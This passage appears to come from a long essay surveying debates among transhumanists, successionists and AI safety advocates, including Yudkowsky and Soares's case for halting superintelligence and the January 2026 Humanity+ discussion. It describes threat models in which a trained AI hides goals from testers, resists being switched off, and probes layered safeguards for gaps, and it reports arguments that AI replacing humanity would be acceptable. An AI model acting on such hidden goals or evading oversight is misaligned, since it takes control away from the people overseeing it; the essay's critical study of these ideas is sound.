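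Milan Ćirković (2026), an astronomer in Belgrade, replied to Becker with considerable hostility in *The penalty of Adams*, a review for the Journal of Posthuman Studies. He calls research on existential risk the foundation of all thinking about the future, because nobody's preferred future can happen if humanity dies out first. He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence a fantasy while demanding heavy regulation of the companies trying to build it, and by calling space settlement impossible while complaining about its cost.

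Neither position is contradictory. A government might reasonably stop a company from draining a river to power a perpetual motion machine, and the case would be stronger because the machine cannot work. Becker could make the same argument about data centres and rockets. He would contradict himself only if he wanted the regulation to prevent a superintelligence he thinks nobody can build.

Ćirković argues more convincingly against the division between social and technological problems. He cites the novelist Ursula Le Guin's definition of technology as the "active human interface with the material world" and argues that technology includes social solutions too. So broad a definition would make techno-optimism nearly meaningless, since almost everyone hopes that people will find some way to solve their problems. But many solutions are both social and technological. Vaccination requires a vaccine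 and a health service that can persuade people to take it, as Danaher recognised when he based his modest techno-optimism on institutions.

The other book under review, Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), pairs transhumanists with environmental thinkers who would welcome a world without people. Ćirković answers that most living transhumanists do not consider human extinction necessary or desirable, though he cites no survey. He adds that new forms of life do not have to eliminate old ones, since bacteria thrived after more complex cells evolved, and birds and lizards did well in the age of mammals. These examples show only that humans could live alongside posthumans, because many other species have died out when a stronger competitor arrived.

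Ćirković uses the same examples to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares's fears of AI as "doomsterism". He is a committed transhumanist who defends the study of existential risk but thinks superintelligence is unlikely to destroy us. This combination of views would be hard to explain if transhumanism and AI safety advocacy were one ideology.

### What common origins can and cannot show

Knowing where an idea came from can help people judge those who hold it. People who have read the same books and argued on the same mailing lists are likely to share assumptions that none of them thinks to question. Their agreement that AI is dangerous is also weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached that conclusion independently. Critics who trace the warnings back to a few extropians in the 1990s are right to discount some of the apparent consensus.

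The same discount applies to optimism about AI, since many people who are confident that AI will be wonderful learned their optimism from the same circle. This history matters much less once someone who never belonged to the circle has examined the arguments and found them convincing.

A claim's origins cannot show that it is false. Galton founded eugenics, but he also developed statistical correlation, which gives the right answer no matter who uses it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point by applying the critics' method to the critics themselves. It traces their language about secular religion and the end of the world to arguments among twentieth-century theologians over whether Christians should expect to build the kingdom of God on Earth. Descent from that dispute does not refute Torres, just as descent from eugenics does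 not refute transhumanism. A critic has to find something wrong with what people believe now, as Gebru and Torres do when they argue that nobody can test a machine meant for every purpose.

Shared origins also do not show that one belief depends on another. Most of the first people to warn about superintelligence were transhumanists, perhaps because few others thought that anyone would build it. The warning does not depend on transhumanism if people who reject transhumanism can still accept the warning.

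### Opponents of transhumanism who want superintelligence prohibited

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence in October 2025. So did Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Bannon is hostile to transhumanism in general. His programme, War Room, had a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, whose book *Dark Aeon* (2023) describes transhumanism as a war against humanity.

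Religious objections to transhumanism are older than the dispute over AI. In its 2008 bioethics instruction, *Dignitas Personae*, the Vatican warned that using genetic engineering to improve people rather than to treat disease would promote a eugenic mentality. Gebru and Torres share that fear, though they would disagree with Bannon about almost everything else.

The signatories could unite because the statement requires little agreement. It acknowledges that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, then lists concerns that range from the loss of jobs, freedom and dignity to human extinction. A supporter of the prohibition has to believe that superintelligence might do something terrible, and that forbidding it would help without unacceptable drawbacks. A Catholic who thinks that God made humans in his image can believe both without wanting eternal youth or caring how many people could live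 around other stars, and so can a trade unionist who wants to protect her members' jobs.

The alliance therefore shows that AI safety advocates can argue for a prohibition without transhumanist premises, but not that their argument is sound, since people can support the same measure for different bad reasons. Some of AI safety advocates' priorities do depend on contested values. Without an ethical theory like Bostrom's, few people would accept a delay of millions of years for a small reduction in risk. Only someone who wants humanity to become posthuman, or at least to have the choice, will count its failure to do so as an existential disaster.

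The allies also disagree about other technologies. Yudkowsky favours gene therapy for intelligence, which many religious conservatives would oppose almost as strongly as superintelligence. A transhumanist who helps to build a movement against dangerous technology may find that some of its members want to ban embryo selection next. The size of this risk depends on how narrow the allies can keep their demands.

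They will disagree most sharply about when to lift the prohibition. Yudkowsky would presumably welcome the scientific consensus and public support that the statement requires. Bannon and Allen object to the posthuman future itself, so proof that the machine was safe would not satisfy them. They could keep the prohibition in force by persuading enough of the public not to support lifting it.

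## Whether transhumanism welcomes AI successors

The posthuman future that Bannon and Allen oppose could take at least three forms. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that a posthuman might be a completely synthetic AI, an enhanced upload, or a biological human profoundly changed by many small improvements. A person could become posthuman through enhancement, and perhaps through uploading, but nobody could become an AI that engineers had built from scratch. People could only live alongside such an AI or give way to it.

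The word "successor" obscures this difference. An early draft of the *FAQ* that circulated among the extropians defined a posthuman as a "human successor" that has changed too much to be merely human, and added that it could be completely synthetic. This definition covers both a woman who has reversed her own ageing and a machine that has outlived everyone. Most transhumanists hope to be like the woman, but successionists would also welcome the machine.

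### What transhumanist principles imply for each future

Enhancement is the easiest case. The Transhumanist Declaration supports wide personal choice over life extension and similar techniques. A woman might have little in common with her younger self after three centuries of treatments, but she would have chosen each one and could have stopped at any point.

Uploading also raises the question of whether a person would survive it. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined an operation in which the patient stays conscious while a machine gradually takes over the work of her brain. If the result is only a copy, the patient dies, however accurate the copy is. Under Sandberg's right of morphological freedom, only the patient could decide to take that risk.

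The Declaration's concern for the well-being of artificial intellects gives some support to welcoming AI successors with no human past. People who build a conscious machine ought to treat it decently, as parents ought to treat their children, but parents are not obliged to give up their lives for their children. Bostrom's view that human beings are not disposable also counts against replacing them.

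Successionists can find more support in Max More's 1990 definition, because the evolution of "intelligent life" could continue after humans had died out. More wanted "life-promoting" values to guide that evolution and was hardly recommending replacing humans, but his definition does not rule it out. Transhumanist principles therefore support enhancement and permit voluntary uploading and the creation of new kinds of mind. They do not support replacing people who want to go on living, unless one reads More's definition apart from his other writing.

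### Successionists from Moravec to Faggella

Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), predicted a world in which humanity had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He reasoned that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that they store more and more of it in books and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture will no longer need human bodies. He thought this would also prevent a great waste, because much of what a person has learned dies with her. In *After Life* (1989), he judged that machines already had mental lives as rich as those of insects, and expected their descendants to design still more intelligent ones.

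Moravec wanted machines to carry on human culture and expected them to become conscious. Whether they do matters more than he allowed, because a machine could store every symphony and compose new ones without anybody enjoying the music. It is doubtful that culture would then have survived in any sense worth caring about.

Elon Musk testified at a trial in 2026 that he had asked Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk said Page answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and had an interest in presenting himself as humanity's defender, so his account needs some corroboration. The physicist Max Tegmark partly corroborates it. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*,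 he recalled that at Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. But Page could have believed this without thinking that human extinction would be fine.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to develop reinforcement learning (training a machine through rewards), thinks people have little choice. He gave Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists on his podcast, an argument with four steps:

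1. No government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession is inevitable. The first step of his argument is weaker than it looks, because restricting a dangerous technology does not require a world government. A handful of countries could do a great deal if they alone had the chips and the expertise. Even if every step is right, it follows only that power will pass either to AI or to "augmented humans", so the argument gives a transhumanist no reason to prefer the AI.

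Sutton has other reasons for welcoming AI successors. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* describes AI as the next big step in the universe's development, which people should embrace "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as strangers. Regarding them as offspring does not make them any less dangerous. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would calmly hand power to a future generation of them.

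Sutton agreed that people should want change to be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This is a serious condition, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that succession is inevitable. If succession will happen whatever anyone wants, people who object can't refuse it. At most, they could hope that the machines would leave them and their homes alone. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also considers it unethical for humans to treat powerful AIs as slaves.

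Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to turn succession into a goal. He defines a "worthy successor" as an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value", according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the abilities, but abilities alone don't seem to produce it. A chess program that beats every living player has no more moral value than one that loses to children. Faggella does not accept every successor, and in his conversation with Robert Wright (2026) he discussed kinds of succession to avoid.

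In September 2025, Faggella held a symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel reports in *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that when a guest suggested AI could remain just a tool, Faggella replied that the guest was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree.

Some people who could accept an AI successor would do so only on certain conditions. The astronomer Martin Rees's condition is consciousness, and his episode of the podcast The Trajectory is titled *If they're conscious, we should step aside*. The conditions in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* include consciousness, distinct individuals instead of a single hive mind, and an interest in art, science and philosophy. According to the post, a machine that only wanted paperclips would still study physics, because physics would help it make them,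 but would have no such reason to care about music. A successor could therefore be an excellent scientist and still lack much of what people value.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation of why such ideas spread. People who build AI while fearing it may be dangerous feel torn, and successionism lets them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. This may explain some of successionism's recent appeal, but the explanation fits Moravec less well, since nobody in 1988 was close to building such a machine.

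### The argument that delay favours the human species

Most successionists appeal to evolution or the cosmos. Some effective altruists have a more careful argument, which is directed at utilitarians who want to delay AI. It does not imply that human extinction would be good. It is meant to show that the usual case for delay depends on preferring the human species, which utilitarians are not supposed to do. The usual case, which comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, has two premises:

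1. Reducing existential risk even slightly matters far more than reaching a good future sooner.
2. Delaying AI would reduce existential risk, because researchers would have more time to learn how to align it.

The critics accept that this reasoning works for an asteroid, which would kill everyone and leave nobody to build a civilisation. They then add premises of their own:

3. AIs that killed or overpowered humanity could go on to build a civilisation across the galaxy.
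4. Utilitarians care about well-being, or the satisfaction of preferences, no matter what species has it or what material its brain is made of.
5. Nobody has shown that a civilisation of AIs would contain less well-being than a human one.

If all this is right, an AI takeover would not waste the future as an asteroid strike would. The critics conclude that people who treat the two as equally bad must assume that the human species matters for its own sake. They compare a takeover to the ordinary replacement of generations, in which everyone now alive dies and others inherit the world.

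The remaining concern is the harm to people alive today, which the critics agree would be terrible. But delay would harm them too. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, and that without the pause AI would have prevented all deaths during those years. About 68 million people die each year, so the pause would result in 680 million deaths, or roughly 8% of the world's population, in exchange for lowering everyone's risk by one percentage point. If a pause reduced the risk much faster than this, or if AI medicine took decades to arrive, waiting could save more lives by the same calculation.

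### Whether a successor would have anything worth having

The third and fourth premises are fairly safe, and the dispute is mainly about the fifth. The AIs might not be conscious, in which case nobody would enjoy the civilisation they built. Or they might be conscious but want nothing worthwhile, as Yudkowsky feared when he argued that value is fragile. The critics reply that this uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation might be much worse than ours or much better, and that people should therefore suspend judgement.

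Being unsure whether an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one does not justify treating the two as equal. Suppose an AI civilisation would on average be worth 99% as much as a human one. Preventing a takeover would then matter only a hundredth as much as preventing total extinction, but on the assumptions behind Bostrom's figure of 10 million years, removing one percentage point of takeover risk would still justify a delay of 100,000 years. The critics' argument therefore requires the expected value of the AI civilisation to be at least equal to ours, or extremely close to it, and the mere possibility that AIs will flourish does not establish this.

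A utilitarian can have a reason to delay building AI successors even if the expected value of an AI civilisation equals that of a human future. Suppose a human future is worth 1 and an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. The AI civilisation's expected value is 1, so a utilitarian who had to choose today would be indifferent. But if people could wait until they knew which kind of AI they were about to build, they could keep the human future in the bad case and choose the AI civilisation in the good case, for an expected value of 1.5. This argument doesn't require a preference for humans, but it does assume that researchers would use the time to learn something about machine consciousness and values, and that those in charge would act on what they learned.

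The critics are right that some people who call themselves utilitarians would still prefer a human future even if they knew the AIs would be just as happy. Those people have to defend that preference on grounds other than happiness.

### What people owe one another and what they owe to AI

One defence is that people may care about their own descendants without claiming that those descendants are the best possible beings. In *Why I am not a successionist*, an essayist who thinks the risk from AI is low in absolute terms still prefers a future with our actual descendants, even if they spread across the planets more slowly and with less total well-being than AI successors would. Many parents would refuse to exchange their daughter for a cleverer and happier girl, and few of us think they are making a mistake.

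The critics suspect that hardly anyone cares much about the species as such. In one of their thought experiments, everybody alive gets another hundred years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the alternative, everybody has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans take their place. Most people would presumably choose the utopia. But this shows only that they would not make an enormous sacrifice for the survival of the species. A fairer test would give people equally long and happy lives in both cases, and many would then choose to leave the world to human children rather than to aliens.

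A stronger objection to replacement is that AIs might kill us to bring it about, whereas human generations normally succeed each other without killing. If people chose to have few children, lived long lives and left the Earth to AIs they had come to love, nobody alive would have a complaint, though those who value the species might still be sad. But machines that seized the Earth by force would violate the claims of everybody they killed, however happy the machines were afterwards. People also have a claim against a company that exposes them to this danger without their consent. Utilitarians may not recognise such claims, except as useful rules, but most other people do, including transhumanists who believe in morphological freedom. People dying of diseases that AI might have cured have claims too, but most of us think it worse to kill someone than to fail to save her.

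People can respect these claims without contempt for AI. In a series of essays in 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered how people should treat minds very different from their own. He recommended gentleness, because such minds may matter morally, but warned of the danger with the example of Timothy Treadwell, who loved the wild bears he lived among in Alaska and was killed by one. He wanted humans to be nicer than the imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips. A utilitarian might do this by giving more weight to other beings' happiness, but Carlsmith also emphasised the liberal habit of respecting boundaries, which allows neighbours with incompatible religions to live in peace.

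Boundaries restrain both humans and AIs. An AI might deserve to use its own share of resources for things humans see no point in, but it would not be entitled to everyone else's share. This arrangement fits transhumanism well, since the extropians also hoped that people with different ideals would live side by side. It is less helpful in deciding how large a share a new kind of mind should get, especially if that mind can make a million copies of itself overnight.

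In a later interview on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, Carlsmith interpreted a worthy successor as a civilisation that had grown wiser. He described AI as tools that could help people think more clearly and find out what is good, instead of replacing them.

### Shapira and Lumpenspace on whether replacement would be good

Some arguments about whether to welcome AI successors are really about what the successors will be like. Shapira's *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, a podcast debate from May 2026, contains disagreements about both questions. Liron Shapira, the host, fears extinction from AI but calls himself a transhumanist and would accept uploaded humans or other worthy digital descendants. Lumpenspace, a pseudonymous writer, describes himself as on "Team Intelligence" and, unlike the founders of effective accelerationism, cares little about thermodynamics.

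Shapira and Lumpenspace both thought biological humans might disappear, but they disagreed about what would follow. Shapira gave about a 50% chance that everyone will be dead by 2050 and that a bad future will follow. Lumpenspace gave perhaps a 30% chance that no biological humans will exist, probably within two generations, but a chance close to zero that nothing of value will exist. He said that AI would supersede humans rather than eliminate them, and he thought this was fine.

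Their main factual dispute was about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Lumpenspace rejected it. He pointed out that people have more varied goals than cats, and cats more than ants, and that people can examine and change their goals. He did not believe a creature could have godlike powers and the ambitions of an insect. If one did appear, he expected rivals who valued intelligence itself to defeat it.

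Shapira replied that a program built to make paperclips would not get bored, because nobody had programmed it to. It would pursue intelligence too, but only as a means. It could study, invent and fight as well as any rival, then fill the space it had conquered with paperclips. Lumpenspace answered that evolution tends to turn means into ends, as when humans have sex for fun while using contraception.

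That example supports Shapira's argument at least as much. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they ended up wanting something else. Engineers might likewise train a machine to help people and find that it wants something else. The example suggests that goals can change as minds become more complex, but not that the new goals will be worthwhile. The comparison between animals is also weak evidence about minds that engineers produce in another way, because ants, cats and people all evolved by natural selection on the same planet. Lumpenspace's argument from competition would fail if a single machine got far enough ahead to prevent others from competing.

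They spent much of the remaining time on whether a superintelligence could secretly build microscopic robots and kill everyone at once. Lumpenspace thought physical limits on communication and energy would make this impossible. But he didn't think those limits would save anyone, and remarked that "humanity can die in other ways". Whether such an attack is possible therefore makes little difference to whether people should build a superintelligence.

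Lumpenspace and Shapira agreed that a universe full of paperclips would be worthless, but disagreed about one full of complicated things that look horrible to us. Lumpenspace was content with that, arguing that a modern city would have terrified an *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and that we are glad such creatures could not impose their goals on us. Shapira accepted that morality can change over time. He guessed that at least 20% of all the humans who have ever lived would approve of modern life on the whole if someone described it to them fully. But he objected that Lumpenspace would let morality change until it broke down.

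Lumpenspace and Shapira would still disagree if they agreed on the facts. If both knew that a superintelligence would kill everyone and then create art and science beyond human understanding, Lumpenspace would apparently still call it fine, while Shapira would want to know whether the new beings had anything that people could recognise as good. Lumpenspace's comparison with *Australopithecus* does not settle the disagreement either. We are glad that *Australopithecus* failed to control the future because we judge the result by our own values, and those values also give us reason to hope that our successors keep some of them.

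### Wang's rejection of a handover

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected a milder form of succession in November 2026. He wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams. He wanted technology to give all humans "greater agency and empowerment", and feared losing control of a machine a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Wang urged the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, which Sutton accepts.

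People could hand control to AIs without anyone dying. In June, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should let AIs make most high-stakes decisions once the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. He wants AIs that keep reflecting on ethics and change their values as they learn. Humans could live comfortably under such a system and might be governed more wisely than ever before. But if the AIs' values changed in ways people hated, people might no longer be able to take back control.

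Transhumanists could reasonably support either man. Those who mainly want longer and happier lives might accept a wise machine's rule. Extropians and others who prize self-direction have more reason to side with Wang, because someone who lived for 500 years with a perfect memory but had no say in how her society was run would have only part of what they hope for.

Wang was much less clear about how to prevent a handover. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, broadly agreed with his statement but pointed out that Wang had neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked governments to intervene. Fithian proposed stopping the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiating an international agreement with China.

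## A transhumanist argument for stopping superintelligence, and its transhumanist critics, 2025 to 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares asked for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), more than a year before Fithian did, and they argue for it partly as transhumanists. They think superintelligence could one day help bring about the future the extropians hoped for, but that building it with present methods would kill everyone first. Several transhumanists who have known Yudkowsky since the 1990s think he is wrong about the danger, the remedy or both.

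### Why they expect present methods to end in extinction

Companies train modern AI systems rather than programming their abilities line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until its output fits an enormous body of data, and nobody can yet interpret those numbers well enough to know what goals the finished system has. A system that behaves well in training may have the goals its developers intended, or different goals that have so far produced the same behaviour. If it can detect when people are testing it, it can hide any difference between its goals and theirs.

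Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), a critical review by the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco, quotes the book's prediction that such systems would develop "weird, strange, alien preferences". Whatever a superintelligence wanted, it would have a use for energy and materials and a reason to stop people from switching it off. It might kill people without hating them, either by using their atoms for something else or by making the Earth uninhabitable with waste heat from its industry.

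A reviewer for Lawfare considered this unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If someone is 80% confident of the pessimistic answer to each, and the answers are independent, extinction is about 51% likely. That is well short of the certainty in the book's title, but most people would still want to stop a machine with a 51% chance of killing everyone.

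Ben Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky visited his company in 2000 and urged it to stop trying to build general AI, or at least to think much harder about safety. *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, a post to an extropian mailing list (Clark, 2025), quotes Goertzel's reply to the book. Goertzel grants that nobody can be certain AI won't cause extinction, but he calls the leap from uncertainty to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". He is right that uncertainty does not justify the book's title, but it does not justify going ahead with general AI either, unless the danger is small.

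### Why rushing would destroy the benefits

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky writes on behalf of himself and Soares that they dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures". They reject the claim that people must build superintelligence now or go without its benefits for ever. They argue that racing ahead would bring no benefits, because nobody would survive to enjoy them, while waiting would only postpone them. But waiting only postpones the benefits if somebody eventually ends the halt, and opponents of a posthuman future, such as Bannon and Allen, would want to keep it in force.

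Some people object that those now dying of old age would not survive a delay. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would kill the same people, and that the sick have better options. Medical research can continue with help from narrow AI, and gene therapy and cancer vaccines are promising. People who die before a cure arrives could have their brains preserved in the hope that later doctors will revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that nobody has asked the dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, and that their families have not consented to the risk. They call it "mustache-twirling villainy" to gamble everyone's life for a small chance of personal immortality.

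They say that brain preservation offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence would. This is true, but a rogue superintelligence offers no chance at all. A dying woman should compare preservation with building superintelligence, including the chance that it turns out well. If she thinks that chance is 40%, preservation would have to work more than 40% of the time to be the better choice for her. If she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the chance is close to zero, even a doubtful method is better. Few people have arranged to have their brains preserved, though, so at present preservation would not help most of those who die during a halt.

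### Making humans more intelligent first

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people can solve alignment in principle, but that today's researchers cannot tell a real solution from one that merely sounds good. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, compares these researchers to alchemists, who could not tell whether they knew how to make gold or only imagined they did. Chemistry developed despite the alchemists' mistakes, but a mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone.

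Many AI researchers hope AI will solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best human scientists can't would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. They would rather give the problem to more intelligent people. Einstein worked out general relativity from limited evidence by thinking very hard. People one or two steps beyond him or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't.

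The authors call humans "pre-aligned" because an enhanced person would have much the same brain and emotions as everyone else. If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that people have some ability to tell who is kind and who is "somewhat sociopathic". Yudkowsky made a similar argument at a Humanity+ discussion in January 2026. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the recording, he said that "a lot of humans start out friendly" and that others can tell whether an attempt to make them smarter has worked. By contrast, getting a weak AI to say the right things does not show that it will still be on our side when it is vastly smarter.

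Benevolence is harder to measure directly than intelligence. If a researcher had a treatment to make her more intelligent, her friends would have to infer that she was still kind from how she had behaved for years and how little the treatment had changed her. Intelligence and human emotions are not much reassurance by themselves, since von Neumann had both and favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. But if a treatment made a researcher callous, her colleagues could notice, stop offering it and keep her away from the project. Max More recommends this kind of trial and error, and it works here because a slightly enhanced human could not kill everyone if the treatment went wrong.

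Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced researchers might try to seize power. They think good institutions could manage this risk if the researchers were visibly altruistic from the start and their intelligence increased only slowly. They also want these researchers to design a superintelligence whose workings people understand, without becoming superintelligences themselves.

The main objection is that enhancement would come too late. Possible methods include editing genes in adult brains, connecting brains to computers, and selecting or editing embryos. The first two are highly speculative, and the third requires waiting for children to grow up. If parents began using a powerful form of embryo selection in 2030, the first researchers to benefit would be 25 in 2055. Twenty years of alignment work would then take them to 2075, so AI development would have to stop for about half a century.

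*If Anyone Builds It* largely concedes this. It says that enhancement is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032" and cannot run alongside AI development, because even very intelligent people would need years or decades and could not win a race. Enhancement is therefore a way to use a halt and does not replace one. Yudkowsky and Soares are also unsure whether it would work and want people to explore other approaches. A long halt might be more tolerable if enhanced scientists cured diseases faster. But a population with many more brilliant people would also contain more who could build a forbidden AI, so enhancement could make the halt harder to maintain.

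Opponents of enhancement can still support the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares say they will "shake hands" with anyone who wants to shut down development of the most advanced AI, and can argue afterwards about whether governments should ban or subsidise human enhancement. This makes an alliance with religious conservatives easier, but it doesn't guarantee the transhumanist part of the plan.

### The Humanity+ discussion of January 2026

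On 9 January 2026, Yudkowsky, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More held an unmoderated online discussion. More and Vita-More had edited *The Transhumanist Reader* together, and all four had been prominent on the extropians' mailing list. In her invitation, *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) called them longtime friends and promised the audience "better questions—not reassurances".

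Yudkowsky argued that building any superintelligence as a black box, a system whose makers do not understand its inner workings, would end in disaster. When More asked whether the problem was specific to today's language models, he said that other black-box methods would have very similar results. Researchers are learning to read parts of a neural network, but he compared this to playing against an alien whose mind you can read but who is smarter than you and still improving. He had once hoped to build a friendly AI from scratch with a clean design, but after watching how people handled black boxes, he now doubted that they could manage even a transparent system.

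More did not claim that the risk was zero, but he argued that people also have to weigh the harm of not building AI, since everyone is dying of ageing and AI might help. Stellar Moments reports that More found the book compelling as a story but not as proof. He asked why many AIs with different training and under different pressures would all turn against humans, when some might make trade-offs or settle for good enough. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Bill Gates, who wants many things but won't give you a billion dollars. He said that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, will likewise treat you much as a machine with one goal would.

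The example shows that having many goals does not make someone generous. But Gates doesn't kill people for their houses, so indifference does not have to be lethal. Laws, conscience and the power of other people restrain him, and it is unclear whether anything would restrain a superintelligence. Rival AIs might, as More suggested, though they could also reach a bargain that left humans out.

More also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, though Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on them. More thought the models were running out of good training data and had done nothing truly novel. His doubts looked less convincing by September, when Amodei reported that AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors.

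Sandberg takes a position between More and Yudkowsky. He thinks messy systems with changeable goals are more like human brains than a machine with one fixed goal is, and that people can make them approximately safe with several layers of protection. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because each layer has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. If four layers each miss one threat in ten, and their failures are unrelated, one threat in 10,000 gets through them all.

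Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail. After 1,000 threats, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one had passed through all four. An intelligent machine would increase the risk by searching for a path through the holes. Like trial and error, layered protection is much less useful if the first failure kills everyone. Yudkowsky replied that the book's title does not say AI "might maybe possibly kill you".

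Yudkowsky and Sandberg came closer to agreeing on whole brain emulation, Sandberg's name for a detailed form of uploading. Sandberg has long favoured it as a slower path to superintelligence, because an emulation would at first have a human mind's ordinary quirks and values. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who modify one member of the group, study the effects, and proceed step by step until they can solve alignment.

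Vita-More argued that AI systems express preferences, which may be enough to give them moral claims whether or not they are conscious. She favoured "bilateral alignment", in which people expect machines to serve them but also give some weight to the machines' preferences. She compared this to ordinary relationships, which depend on neither side taking everything it can, since people stop trading with someone who leaves them nothing.

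The ethical argument for treating AI well fits the Transhumanist Declaration's concern for artificial intellects, but it needs better evidence than what a chatbot says, because a program trained on human writing will produce sentences about wanting things just as people do. The prudential argument works when the parties need each other. People might gain the cooperation of a moderately capable AI by treating it well, but a superintelligence that could do everything for itself would have little reason to trade. The Human+ AI Project, which Vita-More runs, rejects the usual stories about such machines for assuming rigid goals and ignoring oversight, and accuses Yudkowsky of treating a possible outcome as inevitable.

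### Whether a global ban would need a global tyranny

More also objected that only an authoritarian world government could stop AI everywhere, and that such a government would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, answers that governments already ban dangerous things such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would not make them totalitarian. Building the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could watch a few large sites and leave ordinary people alone. The ban would also prevent governments from building a superintelligence themselves.

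The answer is persuasive about the near future, but the authors admit that if chips and methods keep improving, someone might be able to do serious AI research on a laptop in ten years, so the ban would have to stop those improvements too. According to Mindplex, they propose in their book to outlaw publishing another breakthrough like the 2017 paper behind today's language models, and keeping nine powerful AI chips in an unmonitored garage. Hardly anyone owns nine such chips, but a rule against publishing discoveries restricts thought and speech, which the extropians wanted above all to protect. The rule would also have to last for decades if people were waiting for enhanced researchers.

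Prisco asks who "the authorities" would be, and notes that they are not always wise or honest. He thinks one brilliant person could make a breakthrough with a single chip, so the ban would fail and "only outlaws will have AI". He argues in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) that China, North Korea or criminal gangs would take over the research, and that only good superintelligence can protect people from bad superintelligence.

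If building a superintelligence takes a vast data centre, gangs could not do it in secret, and a ban could work without catching every amateur. Prisco's objection would be much stronger if less hardware were needed. His own remedy has a serious problem, because it relies on superintelligence being compassionate, yet he also says that nobody can align a machine much smarter than us.

The threat from a hostile state is harder to dismiss than the threat from a gang. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* argues that leaders who understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, because it would kill them too. For leaders who did not understand, it proposes monitoring, threats and finally military force, and cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. In the January discussion, Yudkowsky described a scenario in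 which the United States and China bomb North Korean data centres with conventional weapons. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Prisco's account of the event, reports that Yudkowsky would call this a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

The nuclear precedent gives only partial support. Yudkowsky and Soares take comfort that North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, but it did build them, despite a treaty and heavy sanctions. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and the world has survived because they have held back from using them. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that if even one country built a superintelligence, it would kill everyone, so a treaty would have to stop every country from building one, which the nuclear treaties failed to do for nuclear weapons.

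Sandberg thought that treaties, including their dull technical documents, influence governments more than people realise. He was more worried that AI is becoming smaller and more efficient, whereas enriching uranium still takes large plants. He placed AI somewhere between nuclear weapons, which need control from above, and computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check.

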